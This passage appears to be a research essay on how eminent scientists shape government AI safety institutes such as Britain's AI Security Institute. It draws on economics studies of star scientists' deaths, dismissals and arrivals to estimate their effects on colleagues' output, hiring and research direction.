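# How much star researchers shape government AI safety institutes

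## The institutes, the scientists who lead them and how influence is measured

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems or researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The international network of such bodies now has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (2026). Some institutes have put eminent researchers in senior posts, including some who had led teams at the companies whose models the institutes test. How much do these people determine what an institute studies, whom it hires and how much it produces?

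The working hypothesis is that a leading scientist has real influence over which technical questions an institute studies, and can attract recruits who would otherwise go elsewhere, but only within limits that politicians set. If so, the scientist's influence should be most visible in the choice of research topics and least visible in the budget and the mandate (what ministers, laws or executive orders require the institute to do).

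The two oldest institutes have both changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names are abbreviated AISI. The US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Here, "the US institute" refers to the American body under any of its three names.

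### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes share a basic design. Each is a technical government institution with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their core work is testing. Staff give a model tasks related to, say, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and record what it can do.

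The AI Security Institute (AISI) recently compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their makers' servers. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Ministers can use this lag to estimate how long only a few companies will control a new cyber capability.

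AISI also does its own research on remedies. Its topics include alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend), control (overseeing systems that may be somewhat misaligned), safeguards against misuse, and AI's influence on people's opinions. It has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, so whoever shapes the calls for proposals can influence research at laboratories the institute does not run.

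AISI also advises ministers. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee two passages from a letter that AISI had just sent him (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Its senders concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but called this conclusion highly uncertain. Burnham then announced four principles for AI, including human control at every level and independent checks on developers, and credited AISI as one of several sources for the intervention. The letter was sent by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser, and Nate Burnikell, a career official (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). So perhaps the weightiest advice AISI has given went out under the names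 of two people who are not eminent scientists, though the signatures don't show who supplied the technical judgement behind it.

All of this depends on access to models, which AISI has no legal power to demand. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement is. According to press reports it cites, the White House asked the leading American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. Even a distinguished chief scientist cannot test a model that a company will not share, though a well-connected one may help because access depends on goodwill.

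### Who decides

Ministers hold the largest powers. In July 2026 Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* covers the move in half a sentence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, but accept that this would require a political decision to widen its mandate.

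American politicians have been more involved in running their institute. Reuters relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that by November 2026 the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

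Below the minister, it is less clear who does what. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed a chair (the investor Ian Hogarth), an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ, a chief technology officer (Jade Leung), a chief scientist (Geoffrey Irving), a research director (Chris Summerfield) and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning. The US institute divided its leadership in a similar way in 2024. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Elizabeth Kelly as director and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as head of AI safety.

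Titles alone do not show who picks the research topics. Tech Nation's *Research Director*, a 2025 job advertisement, offered experienced technical leaders the chance to run one of three AISI teams or to propose and build a new one. The successful candidate would set the team's vision and work with the chief scientist and chief technology officer on strategy for the whole organisation. So topics can come from team leaders as well as from the people above them.

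They can also come from the administrative side. Burnikell's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, says that as deputy director of AISI's Research Unit he "set research strategy" and led the technical teams. His earlier posts were on government taskforces for Covid-19 and for Ukrainian refugees. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with helping to build the institute's programme of work. Official biographies and government announcements about people stepping down tend to praise their subjects, so neither is strong evidence on its own. Still, the holders of at least four posts at AISI have been credited with some part in its research strategy, so it would be a mistake to assume that the chief scientist's publications explain the agenda, meaning the questions the institute puts staff and money into.

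### Star scientists and three channels of influence

A star scientist is a researcher whose citations, prizes or standing put them far above most of their field. Studies set the threshold in different places. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) counted American life scientists as elite if they met any one of seven criteria, such as very high funding, very high citations, membership of the National Academy of Sciences or an early-career prize. This fairly generous bar admitted 10,349 people, about 5% of the field, and Azoulay and his colleagues acknowledge that the group varies a great deal in stature.

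Bengio is a star researcher by any such standard, but an investor who chairs an institute or a career official who runs its research unit is not, however powerful the post. Scientific reputation and official position are separate sources of influence. Famous chief scientists have both, so it is hard to tell which one accounts for their influence.

A star can affect an institute through three channels:

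- **The output of peers.** Colleagues may produce more or better work because the star supplies ideas, criticism or contacts. Economists call such an effect of one scientist on the work of others a spillover. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found that when a star died suddenly, the quality-adjusted output of the star's co-authors fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down.
- **Hiring.** Good people may apply because the star is there. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, a study of 140 evolutionary biology departments, the average quality of new recruits rose by more than 64% after a star arrived, while the scientists already in post showed no overall gain.
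- **The direction of research.** A star may change which questions other people work on, or keep rival approaches out. After the early deaths of 452 life scientists, articles in their subfields by people who had never collaborated with them rose by 8.6% on average, according to Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*

A star researcher could change an institute's output without changing its research direction, or the reverse. Most of the good measurements concern output and hiring, because papers and recruits are easy to count. Research direction may matter more for a safety institute, since a productive team can spend years on what turns out to be the wrong question.

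### Why a star beside good work proves little

In the departments that Agrawal and colleagues studied, output per scientist rose by 46% after a star arrived. They caution that the star may not have caused all of the increase. Stars may choose departments that are already improving, or something else, such as a large gift or a new building, may both bring in the star and make everyone else more productive. Because of this selection problem, a star's presence at a productive institution is weak evidence that the star made it productive.

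AISI is a clear example of how hard it is to separate the influence of star researchers from an institute's other advantages. It has £66 million a year, priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and early access to unreleased models. An institute with those advantages would attract eminent people, and would probably produce good research without them. Researchers' influence on the agenda is also hard to judge, because an institute may choose a subject first and then recruit the best-known expert in it.

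Difference-in-differences is the standard way to reduce the problem. It compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group. For example, a hypothetical institute called Alder hires a star, who dies unexpectedly some years later. A second hypothetical institute, Birch, never has a star. The figures are papers per year.

| | Before the star | With the star | After the star's sudden death |
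|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 20 | 30 | 29 |
| Birch | 16 | 20 | 21 |
| Gap | 4 | 10 | 8 |

In the middle period, Alder publishes 30 papers a year with its star and Birch publishes 20 without one. This gap of 10 overstates the star's effect because Alder was already 4 papers ahead. Alder's own growth, from 20 papers to 30, also overstates it, because Birch's output rose by 4 with no star. Difference-in-differences subtracts Birch's growth from Alder's, which gives an estimate of (30 − 20) − (20 − 16) = 6 papers a year.

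The difference of 6 papers is the star's effect only if Alder's output would have grown by 4 papers without the star, as Birch's did. If Alder also won a big grant in the year it hired the star, some of those 6 papers are due to the grant, and subtracting Birch's growth can't show how many.

After the star's sudden death, Alder's output falls by 1 paper while Birch's rises by 1, so the estimated loss is 2. This estimate is more trustworthy than the 6 because nobody chose the timing of the death, and no grant or change of fortune at Alder caused it. It is also narrower, since it captures only what disappeared with the person. The other 4 papers could be due to the grant, or to good people who came because of the star and then stayed.

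Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied only the 112 stars who died suddenly, excluding those whose deaths colleagues could have seen coming. They matched each surviving co-author with a comparison scientist who had co-authored with a star who was still alive, and whose output had followed a similar path up to the date of the death.

AI safety institutes don't offer such clean evidence. Agrawal and colleagues had 140 departments and 149,947 articles over 29 years, whereas the institutes' network has ten members, the oldest of them three years old. Their leaders leave by resignation, dismissal or reassignment, and people often resign because the institution is changing, so the selection problem returns. Changes also come in clusters. Between late July and the end of September 2026, AISI got a new parent department and a new director (as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top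 team* (2026) reported), and its chief technology officer left full-time work. If the agenda shifts in 2027, at least three changes could be the cause.

### Four tests for the institutes

With so few cases, the practical course is to take one research topic at a time and ask whether the leader is the likeliest source of it. Four tests serve for this. They are a home-made device for the institute cases, with no standing as an established method:

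1. The topic appears in the leader's earlier work.
2. The institute took it up only after the leader arrived.
3. The mandate did not require it.
4. Comparable institutes without such a leader do not pursue it.

A hypothetical institute has a founding order that mentions cyber and biological risks. It hires a scientist known for work on watermarking, the hidden marking of AI-generated text, and a year later it opens a watermarking team. No sister institute has one. The topic passes all four tests, and the scientist is the obvious explanation. If the order had named watermarking, the minister would be a simpler explanation. If five other institutes had opened watermarking teams in the same year, the likely cause would be something happening across the field, such as a new kind of fraud.

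Each test has a weakness. A match with the leader's earlier work is the easiest to find but the least informative, because institutes hire people for what they already know. Timing is unreliable evidence because new models raise new problems every few months. Mandates are often loose. A mandate to "understand the risks of advanced AI", for example, neither requires nor rules out most of what an alignment researcher might want to do.

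The comparison with other institutes is closest to difference-in-differences, and it too requires a fair match, which is hard to find. The European Union's AI Office regulates a whole market, as Araujo and colleagues point out, and the US institute has a fraction of AISI's money. A topic may be missing from either only because its duties differ or its staff is smaller. Members of the network also influence one another. Their mission statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, commits them to work towards technical alignment on research, testing and guidance. A topic that one leader introduced could therefore spread to the other institutes and then fail the comparison, even though that leader was its source.

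If a topic passes all four tests, there is a good circumstantial case that the leader influenced it, but this is well short of proof. The tests also don't measure how many people work on the topic. A leader's favourite subject might occupy two people or forty, and we can only learn which from staffing and budget figures.

The four tests concern who brought a topic into an institute. They don't measure whether it outlasts the leader, which depends on who stayed to carry it on. A programme can continue because colleagues came to believe in it, or merely because its grants run for another two years. It can also end because a minister closed it in the same month the leader happened to leave. The question now applies to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which lists Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director.

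## Sudden deaths of eminent scientists and the output of their collaborators

When scientists of Irving's or Gal's standing leave an institute, their remaining colleagues may lose a source of ideas and criticism, and their work may suffer. Nobody can yet measure this loss at the AI safety institutes, but economists have measured it elsewhere, mostly by following the collaborators of scientists and inventors who died early. Their results suggest that the loss is real but fairly small, and that it affects people who worked with the star rather than those who only worked nearby.

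### The 112 superstars

Azoulay and colleagues found that 248 of the elite life scientists on their list had died between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger, while still active in research. They used mostly obituaries to identify the 112 who had died suddenly, at an average age of 57. By then the average star had published about 140 papers and received about $11 million in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

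These stars had 5,267 coauthors with posts at American medical schools. For 96% of them, Azoulay and colleagues found a match among the coauthors of living stars. They matched people on past output, career stage, how long ago and how often each coauthor had worked with their star, and how well cited the star was.

To adjust for quality, the study weights each paper by its journal's impact factor, which measures how often the journal's articles are cited on average. This is crude, because a rarely cited paper counts as much as a highly cited one in the same journal.

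After a star's death, a coauthor's yearly output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Part of that fall came from the loss of joint papers with the star. When Azoulay and colleagues counted only papers written without the star, the fall was about 5%, so they give the effect as a range of 5 to 8%. The lower figure is the better measure of spillover because it excludes papers the star helped write. As a check, they reran the analysis with invented death dates for the stars in the comparison group and found no effect.

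The loss grew slowly, becoming statistically significant only three to four years after the death, and output had not recovered by the end of the data. Azoulay and colleagues think grief is an unlikely explanation, since its effects should fade. They suggest that coauthors can keep working from a star's last ideas for some time, and that many don't feel the absence until they next apply for a grant, which in this field happens every three to five years.

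### Why closeness of ideas seems to matter

Recent and frequent collaborators lost slightly more output than others after a star's death, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The differences should have been clearer if output fell because teams had lost skills they couldn't replace, since that would have hurt people in the middle of a project with the star most. Most of the coauthors weren't in that position, as the average pair had written fewer than three papers together, the last nine years before the death.

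Stars might also matter because they help collaborators get grants, publications and jobs. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence of this. Coauthors' output fell no more when the star had recently sat on an NIH grant panel, and former students' output fell no more than that of other coauthors. It also made little difference whether the star had raised unusually large sums. The star's citations mattered more. The estimates imply that coauthors' output fell by about 11% when one of the most-cited stars died and by about 3% when another star did, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for influence over journal editors.

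Azoulay and colleagues found a larger loss among coauthors who worked on problems similar to the star's. The catalogue of medical papers tags each article with terms from a list of about 25,000, which let them measure how far a coauthor's separate work overlapped with the star's. They report a 12.2% fall for the quarter of coauthors with the greatest overlap, but their regression coefficients imply that this is roughly the extra loss, on top of the 6.5% that other coauthors suffered. The total would then be about 17%.

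About 12% of the coauthors worked at the same institution as the star, and their output fell no more than that of coauthors elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is hard to interpret. Local colleagues may have lost a protector in disputes over laboratory space, but the institution may also have given them something to make up for the loss.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a star's influence spreads through shared ideas more than through physical or social ties, within what sociologists call an "invisible college" of people working on the same questions. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that coauthors lost output at all. The extra loss among the intellectually closest coauthors barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Azoulay and colleagues divided the coauthors into four groups by closeness,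 they could not rule out that all four had lost equally. Some personal contact also seems necessary, because coauthors who had only appeared with the star in the middle of a long author list, and so had probably had little to do with the star, suffered no net loss.

### Colleagues in the same department

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) looked for a star's effect on colleagues who never wrote a paper with the star, which a study of coauthors cannot show. It examined German universities after April 1933, when the Nazi government expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors.

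In the working-paper version of the study, Waldinger (2009) reports that within two years universities lost between 13 and 18% of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. The losses were uneven across departments. Göttingen lost 40% of its physicists and almost 60% of its mathematicians, but no chemists. Waldinger could therefore compare scientists who stayed in hard-hit departments with those in departments that had lost nobody. The data covered every physicist, chemist and mathematician at 33 universities from 1925 to 1938.

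Waldinger found no sign that scientists who remained in the hard-hit departments published less than the others, even where the departed colleagues had been outstanding. They should have published less if good colleagues make a scientist more productive. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department.

According to the working paper, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%. These declines are larger than those in the American study, although the coauthors lost were not all stars.

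So the German and American results are compatible, because they mostly concern different people. In Waldinger's data, only 3 to 5% of papers had two authors from the faculty of the same university. An excellent physicist in the same department usually worked on other topics with other people. Both studies suggest that having worked together matters and that sharing a building adds little.

The two studies disagree about old collaborations. In Germany, only people who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years lost output. In the American study, coauthors with no joint paper in the three years before the death also lost about 8% of their output. One possible reason is that most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and many kept working, so former colleagues could still read their new ideas, whereas the scientists who died produced no new ones. Neither study tests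 this explanation.

A dictatorship also changes much more than who works in which department. Waldinger checked whether the dismissals coincided with changes in funding, career incentives or the number of ardent Nazis in a department, and concluded that none of these was likely to explain the results. It is harder to rule out that two real effects cancelled each other out, with the survivors losing good colleagues but gaining their equipment or their chances of promotion.

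### Helpful stars and ordinary partners

Stars differ greatly in how much they help other people. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, measured this using the acknowledgements in 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*, where authors thank people who commented on a draft or supplied materials. An immunologist counted as highly productive after reaching the top 5% of the field in a year for both citations and papers weighted by journal, and as helpful after reaching the top 20% for acknowledgements in any year. Oettl sorted 149 deceased immunologists into four types and followed their coauthors' quality-weighted output, leaving out papers written with the dead scientist.

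| Type | Productivity | Helpfulness | Number who died | Change in coauthors' output, relative to nonstars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | High | High | 35 | −16% |
| Maven | Average | High | 28 | −14% |
| Lone wolf | High | Average | 17 | No significant change |
| Nonstar | Average | Average | 69 | Baseline |

The mavens had produced about half as many papers and received about half as many citations as the lone wolves, but the mavens' deaths did more harm to their coauthors' work. When Oettl analysed the lone wolves separately, he found that their coauthors' output rose by about 12% after the death, though this result is based on 17 people and deserves little weight. The coauthors of all-stars and mavens went on publishing about as many papers as the coauthors of nonstars, but in less prominent journals and with fewer citations.

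Coauthors lost most when the scientist who died had been known for advice and criticism, but there was no clear extra loss when the scientist had provided routine technical help.

Oettl could not confirm that every death was sudden, so some coauthors may have had time to prepare, which would make the estimates too low. Some scientists may also have been thanked in acknowledgements because they were powerful and others wanted to flatter them. But the results barely changed when Oettl excluded everyone who had edited the journal, and flattery would not explain why coauthors lost so much when a maven died.

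A candidate's citation count is therefore a poor guide to how much colleagues at a safety institute would gain from the hire. A less famous researcher who finds the mistakes in other people's test designs may help them more.

Some of the loss may have nothing to do with eminence. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, most of whom were not stars. It compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar people who had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

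Most of this was lost joint work. Averaged over the years after the death, the survivors' patents fell by about 9%, but patents that would not have involved the dead inventor fell by only about 3%. The loss was greater for pairs who had worked together longer, which Jaravel and colleagues attribute to "team-specific capital", meaning the skill two people acquire in working with each other. It was also much greater when the dead inventor was in the top 2% for citations. So stars matter here as well, but losing any experienced partner can reduce an inventor's output.

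Jaravel and colleagues followed 13,828 coworkers who had never patented with the inventor who died, all in firms with fewer than 2,000 staff. These coworkers' patents and citations rose slightly after the death, perhaps because they had more resources or better chances of promotion. The absence of a loss agrees with Waldinger's result for university departments in a different country and century.

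### From collaborators to the staff of an institute

Colleagues can still consult a scientist who has resigned from an institute. Jade Leung, for example, gave up full-time work at AISI but became its vice-chair. Former leaders also continue to publish work that their successors can read. A resignation should therefore be less harmful to an institute than a death, particularly if the leader has had months to hand over the work.

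Some resignations could still do more damage than a death, because a scientist who leaves for a company or a rival institute may take colleagues along. If several people leave because ministers have changed the institute's purpose, the leader's departure is only part of the loss, and the studies of deaths don't help estimate the rest.

The relationship between a chief scientist and a junior tester also differs from that between two professors. More than half of the coauthors in the American study had led at least one major NIH grant, and many ran their own laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues say their results concern influence between laboratories, not the training of junior staff. Younger people may depend more on those around them. According to the abstract of another version of Waldinger's study, also titled *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of the local faculty was very important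 for PhD students but made no difference to professors. If an institute's junior staff resemble PhD students, a good chief scientist could help them considerably without writing a paper with them.

Among experienced staff, a chief scientist who designs tests and writes papers with three team heads would mostly affect those three, so applying the 5 to 8% to everyone on the payroll would overstate the loss. But a chief scientist can also tell people what to work on, which an academic coauthor usually cannot. None of the four studies measures the effect of that authority.

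Publications are an even poorer match, because an institute mainly produces tests of models and advice to ministers, much of which may never appear in a journal. The US institute, having stopped publishing, would score close to zero on the measure used in these studies, however many models it tested. The studies may still bear on the quality of an institute's work. Oettl's finding that coauthors missed advice and criticism most seems likely to apply to institutes too, because a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon needs a sceptical reader as much as an immunology paper does. Nobody knows how large the effect on the quality of such tests would be.

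The 11 stars who worked in the NIH's own laboratories were government scientists, which makes them the closest match in the American data to staff at AI safety institutes. Azoulay and colleagues published no separate estimate for these stars' coauthors. They left this group out when comparing stars by funding and citations, because scientists in those laboratories could not apply for the NIH's outside grants.

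The drop in the American coauthors' output took at least as long to become clear as the oldest institutes have existed. Salaried staff in a fast-moving field might be affected sooner than professors waiting for their next grant application, but steady output in the year after a chief scientist leaves would still be weak evidence that the departure did no harm.

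## Hiring after a star arrives or is lost

Studies of stars who died or were dismissed mostly follow people who already worked with or near them. But an institute founded in 2023 began with almost no staff, so its leading scientists may have mattered most through the people they attracted. The best evidence on this comes from university biology, where a star's arrival improved the quality of later recruits much more than the output of existing colleagues.

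### The first star in a department

Agrawal and colleagues treated the evolutionary biologists at each American or Canadian university as a department, which had about 26 people on average. They defined a star as anyone in the top 10% by number of past papers, weighted by citations. They then looked at what happened after a department's first star arrived from another university in 1985 or later. Of the 140 departments, 106 received such a star.

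They judged recruits by the citation-weighted papers they had published before joining, so the measure excludes any help the star gave them afterwards. Most recruits were experienced scientists, and half had been publishing for nearly ten years or more. The table separates people who had cited the star's work ("related") from those who had not.

| Change after the star's arrival | Everyone | Related to the star's work | Unrelated |
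|---|---|---|---|
| Output per existing scientist | No significant change | +96% | No significant change |
| Past record of new recruits | +64% | +417% | +53% |

The 417% increase looks dramatic because it starts from a very low base. In absolute terms, the average record improved by about five citation-weighted papers for related recruits and about four for unrelated ones.

Only 9% of existing scientists did work related to the star's, so their gain doesn't show up in the average. Much of that gain seems to have come from writing papers with the star. Once Agrawal and colleagues accounted for the number of joint papers, the star's arrival had no clear effect on existing colleagues. This agrees with the studies of deaths, in which it was collaborators who lost output.

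Departments outside the top 25 benefited most from hiring a star. The coefficients imply that the average record of their recruits roughly tripled. In the top 25 it rose by about 55%, though the evidence for that rise is weak, and the output of existing scientists fell by about 46%. So a famous hire may do little for a place that already has plenty of talent, and may even crowd some of it out.

Several findings suggest that the star's arrival helped departments recruit better people. Departments were not already improving before the star came, and recruits got better from the following year. Developmental biology in the same universities showed no such improvement, so a general rise in the quality of the university is a less likely explanation. Allowing for government research grants made little difference. But a star may negotiate new posts as part of the move, and in that case the better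 recruits are partly due to the package.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, although it is much better established that recruits did improve. When Agrawal and colleagues allowed each department to follow its own trend over time, the estimated improvement in recruits rose from 64% to about 180%.

### When the star goes

The same study's coefficients also imply that after a star left, the average record of new recruits fell by about 45% and the output of the remaining scientists by about 21%. Stars may leave departments that are already declining, so these figures probably overstate the effect of losing a star.

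Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, avoided most of this problem by studying the Nazi dismissals and the bombing of the Second World War, two shocks that university departments in Germany and Austria had not chosen. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings.

The bombed departments recovered, but the damage to those that had lost scientists was still visible in 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals. Losing stars did much more harm than losing other scientists.

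This is consistent with Waldinger's earlier finding that the colleagues left behind published no less, because the harm to departments came from whom they failed to hire. At first they struggled to fill the vacancies and shrank. Later they hired weaker scientists, because the people who would have attracted strong ones had gone. Weaker staff then made the departments less attractive to good candidates, so a temporary shock could have a lasting effect.

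A single resignation from a safety institute should do less damage than the Nazi government did when it expelled many scientists at once and made the whole country unattractive to many possible replacements. The comparison with buildings also needs care, because an AI institute cannot work without computing power and access to models, however good its staff are.

A star who leaves but stays on part-time may be a separate problem. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* reports that students fared worse when AI professors kept a part-time university post after joining industry than when they left completely, partly because the part-time post blocked a full-time replacement. An institute that keeps a departing scientist on part-time should therefore make sure it can still fill the full-time job.

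### Why good people follow a star

Agrawal and colleagues did not measure separately the reasons why recruits improved. There are at least four plausible ones.

One explanation is reputation. An applicant can't easily tell from outside whether an institute does serious work, but can see that a respected scientist with other options chose to work there. That makes the institute seem a safer choice, so stronger people apply, and their arrival reassures later applicants. This would explain why the quality of recruits rose even among those who didn't work on the star's topics, and why lower-ranked departments gained most. A new government institute has little record of its own, so a famous researcher should help it most in its first years.

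Applicants may also be right to expect to do better work near stars. In *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, Chandra and Xu (2025) followed nearly 40,000 life scientists who changed institutions. They attribute 50 to 60% of the variation in scientists' output to the institution, and about two-thirds of that institutional effect to the presence of stars. Scientists who moved away did not keep the advantage. The apparent benefit of working near stars is hard to reconcile with the finding that existing colleagues gained nothing on average. The results may differ partly because people who move choose places that suit them.

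Stars can also recruit more directly, by calling people they know. They know who is good, who is unhappy in their present job and who works well together. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that some stars may have brought people along or secured posts for them. The number of recruits was only 2.8% higher in the three years after a star's arrival than in the three years before, so the main change was in who came.

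A star may also be a better judge of candidates. Someone who has designed tests of dangerous capabilities can tell whether an applicant's result was difficult or just fashionable. But the biology study measured recruits by what they had already published, so it could not detect this benefit. If a star spotted a brilliant 25-year-old with one obscure paper, that person would count as a weak recruit.

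Finally, stars may prefer people who share their interests, and those people may be especially keen to work with them. Even without favouritism, hiring can tilt towards a star's specialism, because most scientists are best at judging work in their own. A star who influences hiring in these ways also influences the institute's research agenda.

### How better recruits can change the agenda

In a simple model by Agrawal and colleagues, a department has a fixed number of posts, takes the best applicants from two fields and hires a star in one of them. The star makes the department more attractive to applicants in both fields, especially the star's own.

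In this invented example, an institute has six posts open to alignment and cyber security researchers and scores every applicant for quality. It then hires an alignment star.

| | Best alignment applicants | Best cyber applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the star | 100, 90, 80, 70 | 100, 90, 80, 70 | 3 alignment, 3 cyber |
| With the star | 130, 120, 110, 100 | 110, 100, 90, 80 | 4 alignment, 2 cyber |

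The institute hires the six highest-scoring candidates each time. With the star, the average score of its cyber recruits rises from 90 to 105, but it hires one fewer of them. The agenda has moved towards alignment, although nobody on the hiring panel favoured it.

In the model, the number of posts that shift to the star's field is:

(rise in quality in the star's field − rise in quality in the other field) ÷ (drop from one applicant to the next in the star's field + the same drop in the other field)

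Here that is (30 − 10) ÷ (10 + 10) = 1. The shift grows when many applicants are of similar quality, because a small change in the star's favour then reorders many of them. If the star attracts both fields equally, there is no shift.

The calculation assumes that the institute can give any post to either field. If a minister reserves three posts for cyber security, the star can attract better recruits but can't change how many posts go to each field. A scientist's influence through hiring therefore depends on how many posts the mandate leaves open.

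The model assumes the shift towards related recruits. The study did not test this directly, but its output figures are consistent with it. Related scientists produced about 6% of a department's citation-weighted papers before the star arrived. The estimated gains imply a share of about 18% afterwards, excluding the star's own contribution.

This rough calculation probably overstates the change in direction, because it includes papers that colleagues wrote with the star and counts scientists as "related" even if they cited the star only once. The other 82% of output came from people who had not cited the star, so a department could shift noticeably towards its star's work and still spend most of its effort on other things.

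The initial tilt can also grow, because the four alignment researchers will read applications and recommend friends in the next round. If the star leaves after two years, they may keep hiring people like themselves, and the star's influence on the agenda will outlast the star's contract.

### What a government employer can offer

University departments can often create a post for someone they want and negotiate the salary. Civil-service employers usually have pay scales, advertised competitions and security vetting, all of which weaken a star's influence over hiring.

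Since 2008, the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship has given leading scholars from abroad up to €5 million over five years and a permanent chair at a German university. *Star recruitment and internationalization effects* (Coda-Zabetta, Lissoni and Miguelez, 2024) compared departments that had received one of these professors with departments that had not. It found no improvement in the quality of later recruits from abroad in any group of disciplines. Social science departments hired about two more people a year from abroad, but the number fell in health and life sciences combined.

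Coda-Zabetta and his colleagues suggest that some stars absorbed money that would otherwise have paid for new staff. They also point to rigid recruitment rules, since the award didn't change a system in which only full professors have permanent posts. Neither explanation is proven, and the journals recruits had published in are a crude measure of their quality. But a famous professor can't help recruitment much if the university has no attractive jobs to offer.

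Results were better in Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand than in Germany. McHale, Harold and colleagues estimate in *Stars as catalysts* (2023) that a department's output rose by 12 to 25% within four years of a star's arrival, excluding the star's own work, and that existing scientists' output rose by about 5%. These gains are well below the 46% in evolutionary biology. Coda-Zabetta and his colleagues note that universities in such small countries are very open and flexible, which may explain the better results there.

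Pay is the biggest difference between biology and AI. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers and found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million.

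Companies also compete for the junior people a star might otherwise attract. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), the head of computer science at the University of Chicago describes a student with no professional experience who left the PhD programme for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance.

Some people will accept a lower salary to work with a scientist they admire on a problem they think is important, so a star may be worth more to an employer that can't compete on pay. But the biology studies don't show how large a pay cut people will take, and the pay gap between two universities is usually tiny compared with the gap between a ministry and an AI company. A star is therefore most likely to attract people who care a great deal about safety or public service, or who want a few years of unusual experience early in their careers.

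Keeping recruits may be harder than attracting them. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry. A chief scientist who helps junior staff publish may therefore also help companies find them.

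Vetting mainly limits the use of personal networks. It can exclude some foreign candidates, and a long wait gives companies time to make a better offer. Open competition limits networks too, because a star can encourage former colleagues to apply but can't promise them jobs. These rules should do less to limit the effect of a star's reputation, which attracts candidates before they apply.

These recent studies follow AI researchers as they move between universities and companies. They don't measure who applies to a government institute after a well-known AI researcher joins it, so applying the 64% from evolutionary biology to an AI safety institute would be a guess. The effect is probably in the same direction, but its size depends on how many posts are open and how many good candidates can afford to take them.

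Even a large effect on hiring might do little for AI safety as a whole. Agrawal and colleagues think that departments with stars mostly gained recruits who would otherwise have joined other departments. If an institute's chief scientist attracts someone who would have done the same safety research at a university, the field gains little, though the institute benefits. The field gains more if that person would otherwise have worked on making models more capable.

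## How eminent scientists hold a field's direction, and what changes when they die

A famous scientist who attracts good recruits to one line of work may also discourage people from starting a different one. Hiring data can't show this, because people who stay out of a field don't appear in its hiring data. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), a follow-up to their study of coauthors, Azoulay and colleagues looked for such people by checking who began publishing on a star's topics after the star died. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents die.

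### Drawing a boundary around a star's work

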